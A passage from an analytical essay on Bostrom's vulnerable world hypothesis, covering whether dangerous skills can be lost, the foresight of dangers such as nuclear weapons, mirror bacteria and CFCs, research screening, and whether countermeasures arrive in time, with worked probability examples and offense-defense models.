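Too few people in either group succeeded for the trial to show that the models were useless. Even if the models had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a modest hindrance to a substantial help. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which is a reason for caution. People with the models did get further, however,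 with higher completion at 21 of the 22 steps monitored.

Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single language model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may convey manual skill better than text. They had expected the task of growing cells to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but 55 per cent of the internet-only group managed it. Some skills that seem to require a teacher may therefore need only a good video and enough practice. If so, the barrier was already lower than biologists had assumed.

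The trial made the work easier than a real project in some respects, because the organizers provided the laboratory and materials and let people attempt most of the steps separately. But it tested models from mid-2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. Novices may also become better at getting useful answers from them. Participants had only four hours of training with language models, and those who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

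AI could also reduce the need for skill by controlling equipment that does the work, which the trial did not test. Such equipment may still require training, since Iraq's staff needed time to learn to use the machines they had bought. But if a machine could operate itself and correct its own mistakes, its owner would have much less to learn. The tacit barrier would then depend on who could obtain such machines, and a government might find access to them easier to control than a skill.

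### Which inventions could be lost

Societies could most easily lose the inventions that need rare skills and a large industry. The workforce that built the American plutonium reactors at Hanford peaked at 45,000. Governments can close such plants, stop training specialists and watch for anyone who starts again.

A black ball that is easy to make would require hardly any tacit skill that could be lost and no special industry that could be closed. Bostrom's claim that we cannot un-invent is therefore nearly true for technologies like easy nukes, his main example, though it is too strong for technology in general. It is weakest for inventions that only large organizations can use, and the easy-nukes argument does not depend on those.

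Forgetting may also take too long. Suppose a dangerous skill takes 50 years to die out, and each year there is a 2 per cent chance that somebody uses it to cause devastation. The chance of avoiding devastation for all 50 years is about 36 per cent.

Lost skills could matter more for a Type-2a vulnerability, in which powerful states have incentives to use a devastating weapon. Such a weapon may be difficult to make, so a world that stopped making it might eventually be unable to resume production quickly. But rival states would first have to give up their arsenals and trust one another not to rebuild them while the skills faded. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves regard permanent nuclear disarmament as ultimately a political rather than a technical problem.

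## Whether dangers can be foreseen before they can be built

A government that could make every inventor obey would still need to know which inventions to stop. If invention were exactly like drawing from an urn, the government could not know, because nobody sees a ball's color before the draw. Foresight is evidence about the color before the draw, even if that evidence is inconclusive. If one technology in a thousand is black, a finding that raises the probability for a particular technology to one in fifty counts as foresight. Bostrom's textured balls allow for such partial evidence.

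A forecaster can be right or wrong separately about the capability (what people will be able to do), the harm (what would happen if they did it) and the date. Someone who foresees a capability but not its harm may hurry to develop it, while someone who foresees both but expects them in two hundred years may see no reason to act.

### Nuclear weapons before 1945

In 1914 the novelist H. G. Wells published *The World Set Free*, in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities in 1956. Wells had learned from the chemist Frederick Soddy's writing on radium how much energy atoms contain. He did not know how to release it quickly, and the bombs in his novel go on exploding for weeks. He was still broadly right about the capability and the harm, and his date was only eleven years after the first atomic bombs were used in 1945.

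Ernest Rutherford knew far more about atoms than Wells and made a worse forecast. In September 1933 he dismissed getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine", because physicists at the time had to put much more energy into splitting atoms than they got out. Leo Szilard read a report of the speech in a newspaper on September 12. Bostrom recounts that it annoyed him so much that he went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, adds that Wells's novel had inspired Szilard, and considers this at least as important as Szilard's annoyance with Rutherford.

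Szilard thought that some element might release two neutrons whenever it absorbed one. One splitting atom would then lead to two, then four, then eight, and about 80 doublings would reach every atom in a kilogram of uranium. But he didn't know which element would do this. He applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Enrico Fermi's team in Rome split uranium that same year without realizing it, and the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann didn't find evidence of the splitting until December 1938. No forecaster in 1933 could have foreseen that Fermi's team would misunderstand its results, which may have delayed the chain reaction as a practical prospect by four years.

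Szilard then tried to persuade other physicists to stop publishing. Fermi, by then in New York, reluctantly agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris did not. In the spring of 1939 Joliot-Curie's group published papers reporting that splitting uranium releases extra neutrons. Within days of the second paper, two German scientists alerted their country's military to the possibility of a bomb.

The campaign had more success in 1940, when American physicists and journal editors agreed to hold back papers on fission. At Szilard's urging, Fermi withheld a measurement showing that graphite could be used to control neutrons in a reactor. German physicists tested impure graphite, wrongly ruled it out and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this delayed them. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing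 on fission, concluded that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin. Szilard's campaign therefore protected some results but could not hide the possibility of a bomb.

Even Szilard, who saw in 1933 that a chain reaction might make a weapon, could not tell whether building it would take a huge industry or a few household materials. That difference mattered most for the color of the ball.

### Mirror bacteria

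Many of the molecules in living things could exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves. Natural life uses almost exclusively left-handed amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) and right-handed sugars. In a mirror bacterium, all of these molecules would be reversed. According to the World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), no such organism exists, and evolution could not produce one from existing life. Immune systems and natural predators recognize bacteria partly by the shapes of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might escape both, infect a wide range of animals and plants, and spread through the environment.

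In December 2024, 38 scientists working in nine countries warned of this in the journal *Science* and published the evidence in a 299-page technical report. They included experts in immunology, ecology and synthetic biology, and two Nobel laureates. They urged that nobody create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerged that the danger was not extraordinary. They thought the ability to create them was at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances.

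Some of the people who gave the warning had wanted to make mirror organisms themselves. The biologist Kate Adamala, who had worked toward mirror cells, now fears irreversible ecological damage and loss of life, according to *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, in Scientific American. She has stopped that research, ZME Science reports. Governments had been funding such work only a few years earlier. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants, worth nearly $4 million in total, to design, build and "safely deploy" mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The scientists behind the warning do not believe anyone is still actively pursuing mirror bacteria, according to *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist.

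Biologists had long foreseen the capability, but they were much slower to see the harm. *Biological risk from the mirror world* reports that when WIRED asked the biologist George Church about mirror pathogens in 2010, he first replied that they could not infect us. He later signed the 2024 warning, and most of the other scientists involved were also skeptical at first. The WHO notes that researchers had discussed the risks informally for decades before anybody assessed them thoroughly. The assessment drew mainly on existing experiments and established principles of biology and did not require a mirror bacterium, so somebody could probably have done much of it earlier.

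Not every expert accepts the warning. The molecular biologist Ting Zhu, whose laboratory makes mirror-image molecules, replied in *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?* (2025) that there was an urgent need to bridge divergent views. He has since said that mirror organisms lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science", according to *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. He and others think it is premature to call for a broad moratorium on early research that could lead to medicines. The biochemist Sven Klussmann, quoted in Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*, thinks the risks are worth considering but opposes restricting research too early.

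Much of this disagreement is about when mirror bacteria could be made and the drawbacks of acting soon, and on those points the two sides are closer than they sound. Zhu's remark is about present-day science, so it is compatible with mirror bacteria becoming possible in ten or thirty years. Disagreement about the harm is harder to resolve. Mirror bacteria could use fewer nutrients than natural ones, and nobody knows how much that would limit them. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, in The Straits Times, points out that some of the predicted effects cannot be confirmed without making the organism. If the warning stops people from making it, they will never find out whether it was a black ball.

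The likely date of a first mirror bacterium has also become less certain since 2024. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell, nicknamed SpudCell, that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. It suggests that biologists are getting better at assembling lifelike systems, though it is not mirror life, or even alive in the usual sense. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in January 2026 that a sufficiently powerful AI model could considerably shorten the time needed to create a mirror bacterium.

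By October 2026 several institutions had responded:

- In January 2025 experts at a roundtable summarized in the UK Government's *Mirror life* called for a clear distinction between mirror molecules, which may be useful, and anything that can replicate itself.
- UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee called for a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror life.
- In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, in *Mirror Life*, recommended a global forum to agree on "red lines" well before the capability exists.
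- On July 20, 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) barred federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms. It acknowledges that stopping all such work, including privately funded work, would take further legislation.
- In late September 2026 scientists and policymakers met in Singapore to develop recommendations for governments.

No treaty bans mirror life worldwide, and scientists have not agreed where on the path toward it research should stop. Mirror life is still the best available case of foresight. Experts described a capability, a harm and a rough date before anybody could build a mirror organism, and several of the few people able to work on it changed their plans. The case may also be unusually easy. Biologists could describe a mirror bacterium precisely long before they could make one because it is the reflection of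 something they already know well, and most future inventions will not have such a model.

### Dangers that experts missed or misjudged

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were a safety improvement when Thomas Midgley and his colleagues developed them as refrigerants in 1928. Refrigerators at the time used gases that could poison people or catch fire. Midgley inhaled one of the new compounds and blew out a candle with it to show that they were neither toxic nor flammable. He had tested for the dangers that people associated with refrigerants.

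CFCs damaged the ozone layer, and nobody had thought to test for that. They are so stable that they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which protects life on the surface from ultraviolet light. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked this out in 1974, 46 years after the invention of CFCs. A year earlier, James Lovelock and two colleagues had reported CFCs throughout the atmosphere and seen no conceivable hazard in them. Even after the 1974 warning, scientists expected only a gradual thinning of the ozone layer, and in 1985 the British Antarctic Survey surprised them with evidence of a severe loss over Antarctica every spring.

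Governments agreed to restrict CFCs in 1987, before the damage came anywhere near Bostrom's threshold for devastation. The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen later argued that this was partly luck. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine, and the people who chose chlorine in 1928 were not trying to protect the ozone layer. Crutzen thought that if industry had developed bromine compounds similar to CFCs instead, there would have been a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in all seasons by the 1970s, probably before chemists understood the cause.

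An expert can also look for the right danger and still get its size wrong. On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. Its designers were among the world's leading specialists and had every reason to get the yield right. They predicted an explosion equivalent to 6 megatons of TNT, but it measured 15. They had assumed that the more common of two forms of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing, but it took part in the reaction and greatly increased the yield. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September.

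In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that the heat of a nuclear explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing more heat and setting off their neighbors until the whole atmosphere burned. Hans Bethe soon concluded that this could not happen. In a fuller study in 1946, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared how fast heated air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy as radiation. The reaction could spread only if the gains exceeded the losses. The losses were greater at every temperature they considered, even though they chose assumptions that favored ignition where they lacked measurements.

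This was the most useful kind of foresight about harm, because it cleared a suspected black ball without a test. It was also an easier problem than predicting the yield of Castle Bravo, because the physicists needed only enough confidence that one quantity was larger than another, not an accurate figure. But overlooking a reaction, the mistake made at Bikini, could also have invalidated the ignition study. The physicists recommended further work for a similar reason, since the argument was complex and its experimental basis was weak.

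Because such mistakes are possible, a calculation can give only limited reassurance. Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a 1 in 1 billion chance of causing a catastrophe, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument contains a serious error, in which case the real risk is 1 in 100. The overall risk is then about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times higher than they calculated, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of error.

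In the ignition and Castle Bravo cases, somebody had at least identified the relevant mechanism or the quantity to be predicted. With CFCs, nobody had connected refrigerators with the stratosphere. Specialists can reduce errors in estimating the size of an effect by checking one another's work and leaving wide margins, but neither precaution helps if nobody has thought of the effect.

### Mapping the space of technologies

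Ćirković proposes asking those questions systematically by drawing up a "metatechnological map". Like the technology trees in strategy games, it would show possible technologies and what each depends on, and it would also show which could endanger civilization. People could then leave the black balls in the urn. He regards the map as an addition to Bostrom's recommendations, not a refutation.

Ćirković objects that Bostrom's urn makes technological development look essentially random. He thinks this leads Bostrom to concentrate on policing and governing technologies after they appear, when directing development at the source would make more sense. He also finds it strange that a paper about the dangers of technology mentions "technology policy" only once. The criticism is somewhat overstated, because Bostrom discusses changing the order in which technologies arrive, and Ćirković accepts that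 mapping could count as the risk assessment Bostrom recommends.

Another reason Ćirković prefers maps to surveillance is his hypothesis that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual. If he is right, heavy surveillance could create some of the enemies it was meant to catch. He calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect," after the astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. He supports the hypothesis mainly with fiction and scholarship on totalitarian ideology, and does not estimate the size of the effect.

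Ćirković explains why a map might be feasible by comparing it to a car mechanic's knowledge. A car has tens of thousands of parts, and a good mechanic can find a fault without knowing each one in detail, because he has a compact mental picture of which groups of parts do what and which tend to fail. A map of technology could be similarly coarse. Ćirković also points to "exploratory engineering", the study of what known physics permits and future engineers could plausibly build, and to forecasting methods that combine expert surveys, patent analysis and computer simulation.

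The comparison to a car makes the map seem more reliable than it is. Engineers designed the car, its parts are finite, and mechanics have learned from thousands of breakdowns which ones fail. No one has a parts list for technologies that do not yet exist or has watched other civilizations fail.

Ćirković anticipates the objection that the space of technologies is too complex to map, and replies by listing pessimists who were wrong. The philosopher Auguste Comte thought that nobody would ever learn what the stars are made of, and Orville Wright said that no flying machine would fly from New York to Paris. Ćirković concludes that the burden of proof lies with anyone who says mapping is impossible, though he admits that such examples do not show it can succeed. The examples also count against him, because Comte and Wright were experts who wrongly forecast what people would be able to do, and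 the makers of the map would have to make the same kind of forecast. Rutherford, for example, would have left nuclear energy off the map because he doubted it was possible.

### Popper's argument against predicting knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a more general reason to doubt that anyone could complete such a map. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he argued as follows:

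1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. If somebody could state today a theory that scientists will discover in 2050, along with the grounds for accepting it, then people would already have the theory, and it would not be a discovery of 2050. Popper thought that no predictor, including a society of scientists or a calculating machine, could work out its own future results before it reached them.

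The argument is sound for the detailed content of discoveries, but a warning seldom needs that much detail. Wells did not know how to start a chain reaction, and the scientists who warned about mirror life do not have a working mirror cell. They could still describe what the capability would be and why it might be dangerous. Knowing the laws of physics also lets people rule out some outcomes, as the ignition study did, without knowing what anyone will invent. Popper himself accepted that some predictions about society are possible, such as an economist's prediction of what will happen under stated conditions.

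His argument does refute the claim that a map could be complete. Some black balls may depend on principles that nobody knows yet, and the map would omit these or mark them as harmless. An empty region on the map might be safe or unexplored. A government could use the map to avoid the dangers it shows, but could not conclude that there were no others. Bostrom's original question, whether the urn holds a black ball, would therefore remain unanswered unless the map showed one.

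### Collingridge's dilemma of control

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can easily change or stop a technology while it is new, but do not yet know enough about its effects to see why they should. By the time the effects are clear, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. CFCs are a good example. Midgley could easily have dropped them in 1928, but he had no reason to. By 1974 there was a reason, but an industry was supplying refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans around the world.

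Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve the problem, so he recommended choosing technologies that are easy to correct, watching for signs of trouble, and keeping alternatives open. That is good advice for most technologies, including CFCs, which the world did replace with substitutes, but it fails for a black ball because the first clear sign of trouble may be the catastrophe. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* argues that governments can't rely on adapting as they learn about mirror organisms, because there would be few reliable early warnings and no sure way to prevent the harm once an organism existed.

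The dilemma is less severe if a government does not wait for certainty. Suppose stopping a technology costs 20 times as much after it spreads as before, and the technology does no damage in the meantime. Stopping it early is cheaper on average if the chance that it will prove dangerous is above 5 per cent. If the damage could be irreversible, the threshold is lower. Abandoning mirror bacteria now would sacrifice relatively little. Few people have plans that depend on making them, and the WHO sees few foreseeable benefits, since chemists could make useful mirror molecules by other means. Abandoning a technology that promised cheap energy or military superiority would mean giving up far more, even at the earliest stage.

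### When the map spreads the danger

A map of dangerous technologies could also help people who want to use them. Bostrom calls this kind of risk an "information hazard". Anyone who issues a warning faces it, as Szilard does in the "easy nukes" scenario. A map would pose more of this risk than a single warning, because it would gather many dangers in one place and show what each depends on.

A public warning about a dangerous technology could lower or raise the chance that someone builds it. Suppose ten laboratories are working toward such a technology without realizing it, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 40 per cent. If a warning persuades eight of them to stop, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. If the warning also attracts 20 newcomers with a 1 per cent chance each, the total rises to 26 per cent, which is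 still lower than without the warning. If each newcomer instead has a 5 per cent chance, like the original laboratories, the total is 68 per cent, which is higher than without the warning.

The scientists who warned about mirror life chose to publish. RAND supports openness in this case, arguing that secrecy is infeasible because the materials and skills are available around the world, and that transparency builds trust between countries. Publishing is also easier to defend when a technology still needs years of work and large investments, because a malicious reader gains little from learning that it is dangerous. With easy nukes, the insight would be almost all a reader needed to build a weapon. Mapping dangers publicly is therefore more hazardous the easier a technology is to build, and Bostrom's argument centers on the easy ones.

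Keeping the map secret would reduce this problem but create others. Researchers could not avoid dangers that nobody had told them about, and outside experts could not correct mistakes. Even a list of forbidden topics without reasons might guide a clever reader, as the missing papers on fission guided Flyorov.

### How an imperfect screen would work

Suppose a government uses the best available map to screen research projects before they begin. One project in 1,000 is black. The screen catches 90 per cent of the black projects, and it wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. Out of 100,000 projects, the results would be:

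| | Black | Not black | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 4,995 | 5,085 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 94,905 | 94,915 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged projects, less than 2 per cent, are black, so a researcher whose project the government stops can truthfully object that it was almost certainly harmless. The screen still cuts the risk per project about tenfold, because about 1 in 9,500 of the projects that pass are black, compared with 1 in 1,000 before screening. To achieve this, the government stops roughly one project in 20.

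If one black project is enough to destroy civilization, the screen raises the chance of surviving 5,000 proposed projects from 0.7 per cent to about 61 per cent. That chance still approaches zero if the projects continue forever.

Stopping one project in 20 could prevent more than one in 20 of the unforeseen breakthroughs if the screen tends to flag unfamiliar work. Some of the scientists behind the 2024 warning about mirror bacteria acknowledge in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, in The Scientist, that many breakthroughs in their field were unforeseen and depended on freedom to do research. They present mirror bacteria as a rare exception to that freedom.

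A second, closer review would reduce the number of harmless projects stopped. Suppose reviewers examine the 5,085 flagged projects and again catch 90 per cent of the black ones and wrongly reject 5 per cent of the others, with errors independent of those in the first screen. They would stop 81 black projects and about 250 harmless ones. The government would then stop only about one project in 300, and roughly a quarter of those would be black. But 19 black projects would go ahead instead of 10, so the risk would fall about fivefold instead of tenfold.

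The American policy of July 2026 has a similar structure. Researchers seeking federal money first judge whether their own work could make a biological agent more dangerous. An independent body reviews the projects that might, and aims to finish within 90 days. Work that clearly meets the policy's definition is ineligible for funding. The reviewers may also audit up to 25 per cent of the projects that researchers have declared harmless, which could catch some that were misjudged. But the policy relies on a list of known kinds of danger, such as making an agent more transmissible or resistant to treatment.

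Any screen depends on such a list, and a detection rate of 90 per cent is plausible only for dangers on it. Suppose half of all black projects are dangerous in ways nobody has thought of, as CFCs were, and the screen catches none of these. It then misses 55 of the 100 black projects, and the risk among those that pass falls by only about 42 per cent. A stricter screen would not help much, since it would flag more projects that resemble known dangers and still pass the unfamiliar ones. To catch those, somebody would have to discover the mechanism, as Molina and Rowland did for CFCs, but before anyone built the technology.

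## Whether dangerous inventions bring their own countermeasures

A dangerous technology that gets past every screen may still do little harm if people have an adequate defense ready soon enough. There are three different reasons to expect that they will:

1. Countermeasures may come bundled with dangers, because the same knowledge yields both a weapon and a defense. A description of a software flaw, for example, shows an attacker where to break in and shows the software's maker what to repair.
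2. Dangers may prompt countermeasures. People who see a threat pay for protection, as governments did when they ordered COVID-19 vaccines before knowing whether they would work.
3. Broad progress may supply countermeasures incidentally, because somebody working on another problem finds the missing defense or because a richer society can afford one.

Each of these sources of countermeasures can fail. A weapon and a defense can come from the same discovery and still differ enormously in cost. People cannot respond to a danger they have not noticed, and progress made for other reasons may arrive too late.

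Bostrom allows that countermeasures could remove a vulnerability, although the urn taken literally excludes this because a ball's color never changes. In his easy-nukes scenario, the danger would end once some technology made it reasonably affordable to stop nuclear explosions from causing unacceptable damage. He adds that such protection against nuclear weapons may be impossible.

### The case for drawing faster

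Maxwell Tabarrok argued in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (2022) that faster progress could make a vulnerable world safer. He treats draws as random but not independent. Nobody knows how risky a technology is before inventing it, but one technology can change the risk of another. If a defense against easily made nuclear weapons came first, those weapons would never endanger civilization. He also assumes that a civilization with every possible technology would be safe, so only certain orders of invention are dangerous.

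He then supposes that every black ball has its own antidote among the white ones. Cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or stronger immune systems might stop bioterrorism, and people might survive easily made nuclear weapons by living far apart. He estimates at most about one black ball for every 500 million white ones, and thinks it almost certain that there are enough antidotes for all the black balls.

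The number of white balls in the urn doesn't establish that every dangerous invention has a countermeasure. A pharmacy with a million drugs may have none for a particular disease. Countermeasures would be guaranteed if a fully developed civilization were bound to be safe, but it wouldn't be if some vulnerabilities are lasting, which Bostrom considers possible.

Tabarrok's simplest example is an urn with one black ball and its antidote. A civilization that draws one ball at a time has an even chance of drawing the black one first, but one that draws both together is safe. He concludes that it is better to have many people drawing at once. In a larger urn, however, the benefit is small. If people draw k balls at a time from an urn of N, then

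chance that the antidote comes before or with the black ball = 1/2 + 1/2 × (k − 1)/(N − 1)

If an urn of 1,000 balls holds one black ball and its antidote, the chance that the antidote is drawn before or together with the black ball is 50 per cent when balls are drawn singly, 50.5 per cent when they are drawn ten at a time and 55 per cent when they are drawn a hundred at a time. If the urn holds ten black balls, each with its own antidote, the chance that every antidote comes in time is 1 in 1,024 for single draws and only about 1 in 400 for draws of a hundred.

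His argument about speed is stronger, because it allows for some time between when a danger appears and when it causes a catastrophe. Speeding up all research equally shortens the time between a weapon and the defense against it. Acceleration brings distant technologies forward by more years than near ones, so he regards it as a kind of differential technological development.

He is more skeptical of governments that try to choose which technologies to slow. Regulators who cannot tell black balls from white ones may also delay countermeasures, and the most dangerous users may ignore the rules. If the United States or the United Nations banned laser enrichment of uranium, he expects companies such as GE and Hitachi would comply but North Korea and Iran might not. He would leave most decisions to researchers, companies and philanthropists, whose mistakes others can offset.

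Dividing decisions among independent people works when others can correct a mistake. If one laboratory wastes money on a useless vaccine, another can still develop a good one. But nobody can offset the release of a catastrophic technology, and dividing decisions among more people makes such a release more likely because any one of them can go ahead alone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

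### Discovery and deployment

One reader objected that discovering a defense does not put it in place. An attacker may need to use a weapon only once, while defenders may have to maintain protection everywhere. But the reader also acknowledged that far more people want to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one.

Tabarrok replied that an antidote should mean a technology powerful and cheap enough to counter the black ball even if both appear together. For example, if a virus cost an attacker $5 per infection, an adequate antidote might be a vaccine at $1 per dose or a mask at 50 cents. Defining an antidote this way answers the objection, but makes it harder to believe that every black ball has one.

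Cost per infection is also a poor basis for comparing attackers with defenders when a disease spreads by itself. If an attacker spent $100,000 and a billion people caught the disease, each infection would have cost a hundredth of a cent. A $1 vaccine would cost 10,000 times as much per person. Yet 8 billion doses at that price would cost less than a hundredth of 1 per cent of the world's annual output, so governments could easily afford the vaccines, though they might not have time to make and deliver them.

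The exposure window is the time between a dangerous technology becoming usable and an adequate defense being in place. If catastrophic use occurs at a constant average rate of h per year, a window of w years carries

risk of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−hw)

If h is 0.05, a risk of about 5 per cent a year, the total risk is 39 per cent over a ten-year window and about 10 per cent over a two-year window. Tabarrok is therefore right that shortening the window can save a civilization, but faster research shortens only part of the window.

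Suppose people discover a defense four years after the weapon and need another six years to deploy it, which leaves them undefended for ten years. If discovery goes twice as fast but deployment still takes six years, they are still undefended for eight years. Now suppose they discover the defense in year 10 and the weapon in year 20. They finish deploying the defense in year 16, before the weapon exists. If discovery goes ten times as fast, they discover the defense in year 1 and the weapon in year 2, but deployment takes until year 7, which leaves them undefended for five years.

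| Speed of discovery | Defense discovered 4 years after the weapon | Defense discovered 10 years before the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10-year window, 39% risk | No window |
| Twice as fast | 8-year window, 33% risk | 1-year window, 5% risk |
| Ten times as fast | 6.4-year window, 27% risk | 5-year window, 22% risk |

In both cases, the window approaches six years as discovery gets faster. Acceleration therefore helps when the defense would have come late, but it can create a danger when the defense would have been ready in time. It helps in both cases only if people can also build, test and distribute defenses faster.

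The risk may not be constant either. Bostrom notes that some black-ball technologies might be hard to use at first, and that several years could pass before an average person mastered them. An early defense would then prevent more of the total risk. Suppose h is 0.01 for the first five years and 0.09 for the next five. The total risk over ten years is still 39 per cent, but a defense in place after five years would limit it to 5 per cent, compared with 22 per cent at a constant rate.

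### Vaccines and the time they take

Edward Jenner tested the smallpox vaccine in 1796, but the World Health Organization did not declare the disease eradicated until 1980. For most of that time, the problem was making enough vaccine, keeping it usable and getting it to people in every country.

COVID-19 vaccines came much faster. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus in January 2020, and the company Moderna designed a vaccine from it within days. This is a good example of a bundled countermeasure, since knowledge of the virus was also most of what the designers needed. But even instant design would have shortened the exposure window by only a few days, because trials and manufacturing took the rest of the year. Regulators authorized the first vaccines backed by large trials in December, and at the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries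 had received a dose.

Other pathogens are harder to defend against. Scientists identified HIV in the early 1980s, and forty years later they still had no licensed vaccine, although drugs had made the infection treatable. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a very capable AI model for predicting proteins might not easily find cures for toxic agents developed with a weaker model.

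Vaccination can stop an epidemic without reaching everybody. If each infected person would infect three others in a population without immunity, an outbreak shrinks once more than two thirds of people are immune. If each would infect ten others, the threshold is 90 per cent. The objection that a defense must work everywhere is therefore too strong for some diseases, but for the most contagious ones, nearly everyone must be immune.

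Bundling can also help attackers, because research on defenses can make attacks easier. Tabarrok himself notes that cheaper ways to manufacture vaccines might make pathogens easier to produce.

### How the balance shifts as both sides invest more

The "offense-defense balance" is the relative ease of attacking and defending, though according to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), the term can refer to the extent of damage, the power to coerce an opponent or the difficulty of an attack, among other things. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) compares how much attackers and defenders get for what they invest. It finds that when both sides invest more, the extra investment often helps attackers at first and defenders later.

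They illustrate this with a simple model of an invasion. A defender must guard ten points along a border without knowing where the attacker will strike, so it spreads its forces evenly. The attacker concentrates its forces on a few points, but needs twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. Each side can usefully commit at most one unit of force to any point. The attacker loses two units for every unit of defenders there, and whatever remains breaks through.

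If each side has one unit, the attacker sends all of it to one point, faces a tenth of a unit there and gets 0.8 units through. With two units each, it attacks two points and gets 1.2 through. With four units each, it attacks four points but gets only 0.8 through, because each is better defended. With five units each, nothing gets through. Investment by both sides therefore helps the attacker at first, because it can exploit thinly guarded points, but further investment lets the defender fill them.

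Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern:

1. At any single point of attack, a full defense almost always works.
2. With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
3. With less investment, the attacker can probably find some point that the defender has left weak.
4. The whole attack fails if it fails at every point, but success at even one point does real harm.

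The second condition matters most for a black ball. It requires a finite set of weak points and a defense that can cover them all. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for future work, and it is uncertain whether the condition holds for them, because nobody has a complete list of the ways a disease could be dangerous.

### Software flaws and patches

Software meets these conditions fairly well. A "zero-day" is a flaw that an attacker knows about but the people who could repair it do not. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a program has N flaws, attackers find A of them and defenders find and repair D. If the two sides search at random and independently, then

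expected number of zero-days = A × (N − D) / N

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each find 20 at random. On average, the attackers will have 16 zero-days, which are flaws the defenders haven't found. If better tools let each side find 50, the average rises to 25. It falls back to 16 if each finds 80, and to zero if each finds all 100. Automated tools could therefore make software less safe before they make it safer.

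This early advantage for attackers may be smaller in practice, because similar tools may find similar flaws. If both sides found the same 50 flaws, there would be no zero-days. But developers keep writing new code, which the simple model ignores. Defenders win in the long run only if they find a large majority of the flaws faster than developers add new ones.

Counting flaws may also make defenders look safer than they are. If both sides find 95 of the 100 flaws, attackers still have almost five zero-days. That is far fewer than 25, but defenders are still unsafe if a single flaw is enough for a catastrophe.

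As with other countermeasures, discovering a software repair doesn't protect people until they install it. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and new tools let attackers and defenders each find 80, independently of each other, but users install repairs for only 40. Attackers can then expect to find 80% of the 60 unrepaired flaws, or 48. That is three times the 16 they could expect if each side found only 20 and users installed every repair.

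*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) raises a similar problem with the finding that high investment favors defense, which assumes that companies will invest. Leading technology companies probably will, but organizations slower to adopt new technology may not, and an attacker with better tools gains an advantage over anyone who does nothing.

An AI company can give defenders a head start by letting them use a new model first. In the example with 100 flaws, if defenders find and repair 80 while attackers still find only 20, attackers have four zero-days. When attackers get the same tool and also find 80, the number returns to 16, unless defenders have used the delay to repair 95, in which case it stays at four. The benefit depends on how many flaws the early users repair and how many other people install the repairs, not on how many flaws the model can find.

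A head start also becomes less useful as a field approaches its limits. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* points out that when models can hardly improve further, defenders' models may perform little or no better than attackers'. The defenders' safety then depends on whether the capability itself favors offense or defense.

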